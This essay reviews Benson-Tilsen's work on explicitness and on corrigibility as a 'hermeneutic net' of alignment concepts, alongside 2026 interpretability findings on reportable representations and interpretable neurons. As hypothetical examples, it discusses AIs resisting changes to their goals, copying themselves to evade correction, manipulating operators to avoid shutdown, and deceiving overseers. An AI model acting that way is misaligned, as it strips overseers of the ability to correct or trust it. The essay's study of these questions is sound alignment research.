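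Benson-Tilsen thinks that if an agent were known to want only one thing, an observer could also predict the outcome without following the steps, because the agent would put everything it learned toward that goal. But it is hard to find out what the goal is and whether it will last. He thinks existing concepts of values don't explain what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world. Agents with different goals can also look alike for a long time, because resources such as money are useful for almost any goal. And any competing aim inside a mind would give it the most reason to change the parts that keep it pursuing a fixed goal.

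People could predict a growing mind without understanding its elements, but they would need a reason to trust its goal beyond its past behavior. A chess program avoids this problem because the rules limit what it can do.

### What language models can report

The step from "inexplicit for the mind" to "inexplicit for the observer" is weakest when the observer has instruments that the mind lacks. Anatomists with microscopes can see neurons, which people can't perceive in themselves. Researchers who study AI models have even better access, because they can record and change any number inside a model. These cases don't refute Benson-Tilsen, who claims only a tendency, but experiments on AI models offer a way to check how strong that tendency is. His essays predate the experiments described here, and he doesn't make this comparison himself.

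In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what their models can report about their own internal states. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change to h in a middle layer would affect the list in the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

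> J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into words, gives every word a score. A high score means the model is disposed to say the word at some point, not necessarily next. The researchers could also work backward to find the internal pattern that corresponds to each word. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was strong just before it answered "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby".

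They then tested how much of a concept the model could report. They recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part built from 16 word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of 6–7 percent of the concept's variance. Yet when they swapped only this part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, adjusted to the same strength, this happened in 5 percent of trials, and in none once the researchers stopped the remainder from reactivating the word patterns.

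The model therefore could not report most of what it represented about a concept, which fits Benson-Tilsen's point about honesty. The researchers had isolated this unreportable part and could alter it, but saying what it means is harder. The method that turns patterns into readable words is designed for the reportable part, so researchers need other tools for the rest.

The study also provides some evidence for his claim that gains in explicitness occur together. The researchers chose the word patterns only because the model could report them, but found that it also used them for multi-step reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so all four tasks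 drew on the same representation.

Another swap produced something closer to a Doppelgänger. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, whereas an observer who had read only the word patterns would have expected it to write French.

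The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and Anthropic calls it an approximation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to decomposing whole networks and more to monitoring what models think but don't say.

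### Neurons with one main job

Near the end of "Explicitness", Benson-Tilsen describes the kind of mind he would like to deal with. Each subject would have one central element with a word attached, and the mind would use that word whenever it thought about the subject. Every element would do "X and only X". He thinks such a mind is unlikely because different combinations of elements can do the same job, much as one can rewrite a sentence in different words.

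Neural networks long seemed nothing like this. Many of their neurons, the units that each output a single number, responded to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they have more concepts to represent than neurons.

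In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output, so a neuron with two different jobs can count as two clean poles. The figures also depend on what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

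Cammarata and his colleagues at the AI company Goodfire followed this with a more technical test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that break a network's activity into simpler features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe that activity just as sparsely.

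An observer may still have too much to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Other researchers doubted Cammarata's essay when it came out. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

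In Part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

This neuron would be explicit in Benson-Tilsen's sense only if the rest of the model could use it wherever it was relevant, for instance to notice that the program and the evangelist share a name, or to explain where an answer came from. A researcher's ability to say what the neuron does isn't enough. Like the neuron, Benson-Tilsen's habit of typing his password serves only one purpose, and he finds the password hard to say aloud.

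A single job can also be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually still recalls a fact correctly unless researchers alter many of its neurons. Most of these neurons represent ideas related to the fact, so an observer can usually understand each one, but understanding one doesn't reveal where the others are. Readable neurons do make the search easier. In Part 2, they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training, although they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that purpose.

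## Making the concepts of alignment research explicit

Researchers' own concepts can be inexplicit too. In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), Benson-Tilsen argues that the only promising routes to an aligned AGI start from ideas that are expressed in everyday words and rest on intuitions nobody has fully spelled out. He calls such ideas pretheoretical and thinks researchers will have to improve many of them together.

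His main example is corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He quotes a description of an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it. The agent believes that it is unfinished, that its design may contain mistakes, and that the people trying to fix them are doing something good. If it calculates that it should do something drastic, it doubts the calculation and asks before acting.

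Benson-Tilsen finds this compelling but can't turn it into a specification. Words like "mistake" and "good" depend on people's sense of what they want, and the best-known formal concept for that is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. An agent that maximizes a fixed utility function can discover that it was wrong about the facts, but it has no reason to think the scores are wrong. It also has a reason to resist if its programmers try to change the scores, because the change would lead to outcomes that its current scores rank lower. Benson-Tilsen writes that utility functions capture only some of what people mean by corrigibility, and that other formal proposals capture other parts.

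### Three ways to handle a vague concept

A researcher can keep using a vague concept, which stays flexible enough to cover everything people hoped for. But people may use it inconsistently, and it gives little help with a design. Replacing it with a formal concept that covers part of its meaning allows more precise analysis, but the part left out may be the reason the idea looked promising.

The researcher can also drop the concept. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is right for "anger", since building an AI that never feels angry wasn't a promising plan anyway. He thinks it is wrong for "wanting", because a very useful AI would have to choose actions for their results, so someone has to ask what determines the results it aims for. He compares people who avoid the question to the programmers in Greenspun's tenth rule, an old joke that every sufficiently complicated program in C or Fortran contains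 a slow, buggy version of half of the language Lisp. They will need the idea of wanting anyway, so they will end up with a poor substitute for it, a conceptual Doppelgänger.

### The plan for an honest AI

Benson-Tilsen uses an invented dialogue to show the problems a partial replacement can cause. In the dialogue, Ḥaḥam wants to make AI safe by making it honest, and Rasha criticizes the plan.

Ḥaḥam would ask the AI what each of its plans would lead to and reject the bad ones. Rasha answers that if nobody has aimed the AI at good results, all its plans with large effects will be bad. Ḥaḥam would have to reject all of those, and the AI would be aligned only in the sense that a sponge is, because it would do nothing significant. Ḥaḥam then suggests asking the AI what it is trying to do, so that engineers can correct its aims. To get honest answers, he would train a second system, a reporter,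 to read facts from the AI's internals.

Rasha points out that people can train the reporter only on facts they can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze. Ḥaḥam hopes that accurate reporting is a simple enough goal to carry over to ideas no person has had. But the reporter would then have to understand and explain those ideas, which takes a lot of general intelligence, so someone would have to align it too. Ḥaḥam replies that the reporter could be much weaker than the AI because it can borrow the AI's ideas. Rasha doubts this, and adds that deleting whatever the reporter identifies as knowledge of how to manipulate people would encourage conceptual Doppelgängers.

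According to Benson-Tilsen, honesty looked promising because an honest speaker is the same mind that makes the plans, "looking out from behind the same eyes". Its answers would draw on the beliefs it acts on, so it couldn't keep a plan separate from them. A reporter is a separate system, so Ḥaḥam lost this advantage as soon as he introduced one. He could do good research on reporters for years without noticing that it no longer served his goal.

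The original intuition also assumes a unified mind, which either always acts as if a statement is true or always acts as if it is false. Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage showed that current models aren't always unified in this way.

The dialogue is fiction, so it can show how a plan might lose its purpose but not how often real plans do. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed research on such reporters under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Benson-Tilsen says they seem perfectly aware that the concepts are problematic.

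An imperfect concept of honesty may also be good enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that a concept only has to withstand the pressure a particular AI puts on it. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept, which he calls "schmonesty", could still be honest in all the cases that matter. This is more likely if it treats honesty as a limit on its behavior rather than something to maximize. Carlsmith is more concerned about manipulation, where he thinks a superintelligent AI would have to extend the human concept in ways people would endorse, even to cases they can't understand.

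### Why one question leads to others

Benson-Tilsen considers the sentence "a corrigible agent doesn't optimize to deceive the operators". The sentence is useful only if an agent that fits it doesn't trick people, and that depends on how each word is defined. If "deceive" means saying something false, the agent could mislead the operators with carefully chosen truths. If "optimize" covers only deliberate planning, it could mislead them out of a habit learned in training. If "operators" means the people at the keyboard, it could deceive the managers who decide whether to keep it running. And whoever defines "corrigible" has to show why such an agent wouldn't deceive.

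Defining a word raises these problems again for the words in the definition. Suppose "optimize" means steering the world into a small set of possible states. Then "world" has to include the agent's own thoughts, because if the operators inspect those thoughts directly, the agent could trick them by changing how it thinks. A researcher who began with corrigibility now has to decide what counts as part of the world. The researcher can adjust the meaning of "optimize" only so far to suit this one sentence, because the word also has to fit other claims, such as that optimization can't naturally be both strong and wide-ranging without being fully general.

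Benson-Tilsen thinks people usually give up at this point, or stretch an old concept to cover the gap. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers someone a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one behind. A common argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already there or not, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. Most people say "that's weird" and move on, or call the problem incoherent. Benson-Tilsen speculates that timeless decision theory, a newer account of rational choice, grew out of taking this oddity seriously.

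He also suspects that researchers can't reach some better concepts by changing one idea at a time, because each change alone makes their thinking worse. He compares the necessary step to a climbing move in which the climber lets go of the wall with most or all limbs and has to catch several holds at once. In the terms of his January 2023 essay, such a change would be diasystemic novelty in the researcher's mind.

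### All the concepts at once

Hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, describes how readers use the context to understand a passage, then see the context differently once they understand the passage. Benson-Tilsen proposes treating the concepts of alignment together in this way. He lists just over a hundred words for them, including "belief", "flaw", "boundary" and "time".

A researcher would at first analyze each concept only far enough to make it useful elsewhere. For "action", this means collecting examples, intuitions, formal definitions and contradictions. Someone who later works on "decision" might try the sentence "a decision is when an agent selects an action". They wouldn't have to stop to investigate actions, because they would already have several versions of that concept to try.

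Benson-Tilsen gives steps for analyzing any concept X. In short, one asks what X is, why one wants to talk about it, and how to talk in a way that better serves those reasons. For "corrigible", the analysis might go like this.

The researcher collects examples. An AI that stops when told to and helps its programmers find the fault is clearly corrigible, and one that copies itself to another server to avoid changes clearly isn't. Near misses are more informative. A pocket calculator never resists being switched off, but it has no view of itself as flawed. An AI might obey every shutdown order but also manipulate its operators into never giving one. It is unclear whether an AI is corrigible if it delays a correction because it has spotted a typing error in it.

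The researcher then compares definitions. Benson-Tilsen lists one in which a corrigible agent believes that it is flawed and that its ways of correcting itself are flawed too. In another, the agent treats the human as part of itself and accepts the human's corrections as its own. An agent that doubted itself deeply but trusted a rival company's engineers more than its operators would fit only the first definition. An agent that welcomed every correction from its operators, but believed that it and they together could never go wrong, would fit only the second.

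People also place requirements on the concept of corrigibility that can conflict. They want a corrigible agent to accept corrections and to stay corrigible, but it can't do both if its operators order it to stop being corrigible.

Next, the researcher asks whether the concept can be eliminated. Benson-Tilsen included this question because Mateusz Bagiński had pointed out that people who analyze a concept may become biased toward keeping it. An engineer could try replacing the concept with a list of rules, such as stopping when told to and never hiding errors. If the list did everything people wanted, they wouldn't need the concept. But a list covers only the situations that somebody has foreseen, and people hoped for an agent that also behaves well in unforeseen ones.

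Benson-Tilsen's advice for generating replacement concepts begins with "Make concepts, somehow", then offers exercises such as repeatedly restating a thought without its usual words. Alignment researchers could, for example, distinguish an agent that accepts correction from one that seeks it by helping people find what needs fixing.

Finally, the researcher puts the new concepts back into the old sentences. The claim that an agent that accepts correction never optimizes to deceive its operators is false, since the agent could accept every correction and still hide the flaws that would prompt one. The claim is more plausible for an agent that seeks correction, but only if the agent and the operators agree on what a flaw is. So the researcher has to examine the word "flaw" next. If the method has worked, the researcher already has examples and possible meanings of that word.

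### What a new concept buys

Benson-Tilsen uses chess to show what this effort is for. A pawn protects the squares diagonally in front of it, so a white pawn on f2 protects one on e3, which protects one on d4. A beginner can work out step by step that if Black captures the pawn on f2, the one on e3 loses its protection, which endangers the one on d4. A player who has the concept of undermining a pawn chain sees the whole threat at once, and can also use the concept against black pawns on g7, f6 and e5. Benson-Tilsen suggests that researchers write out at length a thought they can't quite express, and then look for a concept that would shorten it.

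Rasha uses the same example to explain why honest reports are difficult. A grandmaster can't describe such a position in terms the beginner already knows, and must first teach the beginner what a pawn chain is. An AI with new concepts would likewise have to teach people those concepts.

Chess players can test a concept by using it in games, but researchers have no comparable test for a concept of corrigibility meant to apply to minds far more capable than today's.

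### Judging conceptual work

Carlsmith makes this difficulty central in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). People can judge work in some fields by a metric, such as how well a model predicts text, and in most sciences by testing predictions and checking proofs. For what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much theoretical work on agency, they can only think and argue. He thinks humans have a weak record at this, because disagreements last so long. The theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, since physicists could test it, but "Logical Induction" does, presumably because its proofs can't establish that it has defined the right thing.

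Carlsmith still expects that safe superintelligence will require conceptual research. But he is more optimistic about experimental work and would have AI systems do a great deal of it, partly to find better ways to judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them can find them with an AI's help.

This is a good reason to start with experiments even if Benson-Tilsen is right about the concepts. It also suggests a way to test his method. If it works, people who have prepared a group of concepts together should find more planted errors in alignment proposals than people who spent the same time on ordinary reading.

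AI systems could also make it practical to build the net. A hundred-odd words form more than 5,000 pairs, and at an hour per pair, one researcher would need over two and a half years. Benson-Tilsen expects relatively few of the connections to be essential, but someone has to identify them. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns against relying on AI for "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, adds that optimization concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, an AI's analysis of "flaw" could read well but be wrong, and mislead researchers who built on it.

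### Too much explicitness, or too soon

Pressure to spell things out can make people's judgment worse. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit illustrates this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It searches through sequences of moves, which a person could follow. But it also relies on a neural network's evaluation of each position, which is based on a huge number of games and is extremely hard to break down into reasons. A Go master who played only moves he could justify would play worse. Kulveit adds that people often reach a conclusion by intuition and then invent an argument for it. If the argument is refuted, they may abandon a judgment that was better than the refutation.

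Benson-Tilsen's method avoids some of this because it starts by collecting intuitions and doesn't require anyone to defend them. Kulveit suggests saying what experience an intuition comes from and how often similar intuitions have proved right. This is hard in alignment because nobody has a track record with minds more capable than human ones. Kulveit thinks disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky often result from differences in taste, which they can't settle by playing a game, as two Go masters could.

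Researchers also risk leaving an idea vague or adopting a makeshift formal definition too early, according to alignment researcher John Wentworth. He holds that most of the value in theoretical work comes from turning a vague idea into the right precise one. His work on abstraction began with the intuition that an abstraction discards information but keeps what is relevant at a distance. He then spent most of his effort finding a definition that matched all his intuitive examples and let him prove things.

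Ḥaḥam committed too early. A researcher using the hermeneutic net is more likely to commit too late, since Benson-Tilsen says only to prepare each concept as far as reasonable effort allows. The discussion can also get stuck in what he calls "Wittgenstein's tarpit", where one person rejects every word another uses to explain a word. Asking why anyone wanted to talk about X helps somewhat, because people can drop a dispute that makes no difference to the answer.

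### Which concepts need the work

A commenter on the essay would shorten the list. Many of its words, such as "probability" and "information", belong to established fields, and the commenter sees no need for philosophers to redefine them. The commenter would use those fields to define the less clear concepts, such as agency, then test the resulting theories on AI agents in simulated worlds.

This would save a lot of work, and it seems the right place to begin. But established concepts sometimes fail where alignment researchers need them. For example, researchers needed "Logical Induction" because ordinary probability theory failed in this way. The commenter concedes that such cases are possible but expects little from looking for them.

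*We are confused about agency*, a critical post from February 2026, extends the objection to agency itself. Its author thinks that existing work in economics, statistics, learning theory and other fields is very likely enough to make most of the necessary concepts precise. Agency may be like biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms but no single elegant theory. The author is about 65 percent confident that "confused" is the wrong word for what people know about agency.

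Benson-Tilsen replied that he had searched several fields and found little. He added that people could have said the same of biology before Darwin. He and the critic agree that nobody yet understands what it would take for one system to reliably let another correct it. The critic would study that question directly. Benson-Tilsen thinks this won't work without a better general understanding of minds, because a mind that can modify itself may discard the part researchers have studied.

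### An untested method

Benson-Tilsen calls the hermeneutic net "not sophisticated or tested" and merely the first obvious thing to try. The only attempt to use it seems to be his own. In a comment under the 2026 post, he says that three essays he published on his blog in November 2025 continue it. They deal with the concept of values, which is one small part of the list.

His advice essay of the same month recommends something simpler. He still thinks the most important problems are hard to state, which makes it harder to find funding or collaborators for them, and he tells newcomers that no list of them exists. He warns against crushing half-formed ideas, but also wants people to doubt their ideas until they understand why those ideas can't work. For practice, he suggests a game in which one side proposes a design for a safe AGI and the other looks for the reason it would fail. He advises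 beginners to break about five proposals, do something else for a while, and then return to the game. He wants them to work mostly on complete designs, because someone who studies only one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another.

He also advises drawing bold general lessons from each failure, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then trying to refute them. This provides some of the feedback that the hermeneutic net lacks, though the players still have only their own arguments for judging whether a design has failed.

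His experience as a mentor offers little evidence either way. He has suggested to perhaps ten people that they take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone, apart from possibly some people who ended up at MIRI, including himself. The essay doesn't especially encourage readers to try. He considers it more important to stop research that makes AGI more capable, and he calls human intelligence amplification a better investment than alignment research. In February 2026, after leaving alignment research, he was still "pretty confident" that everyone is confused about agency.
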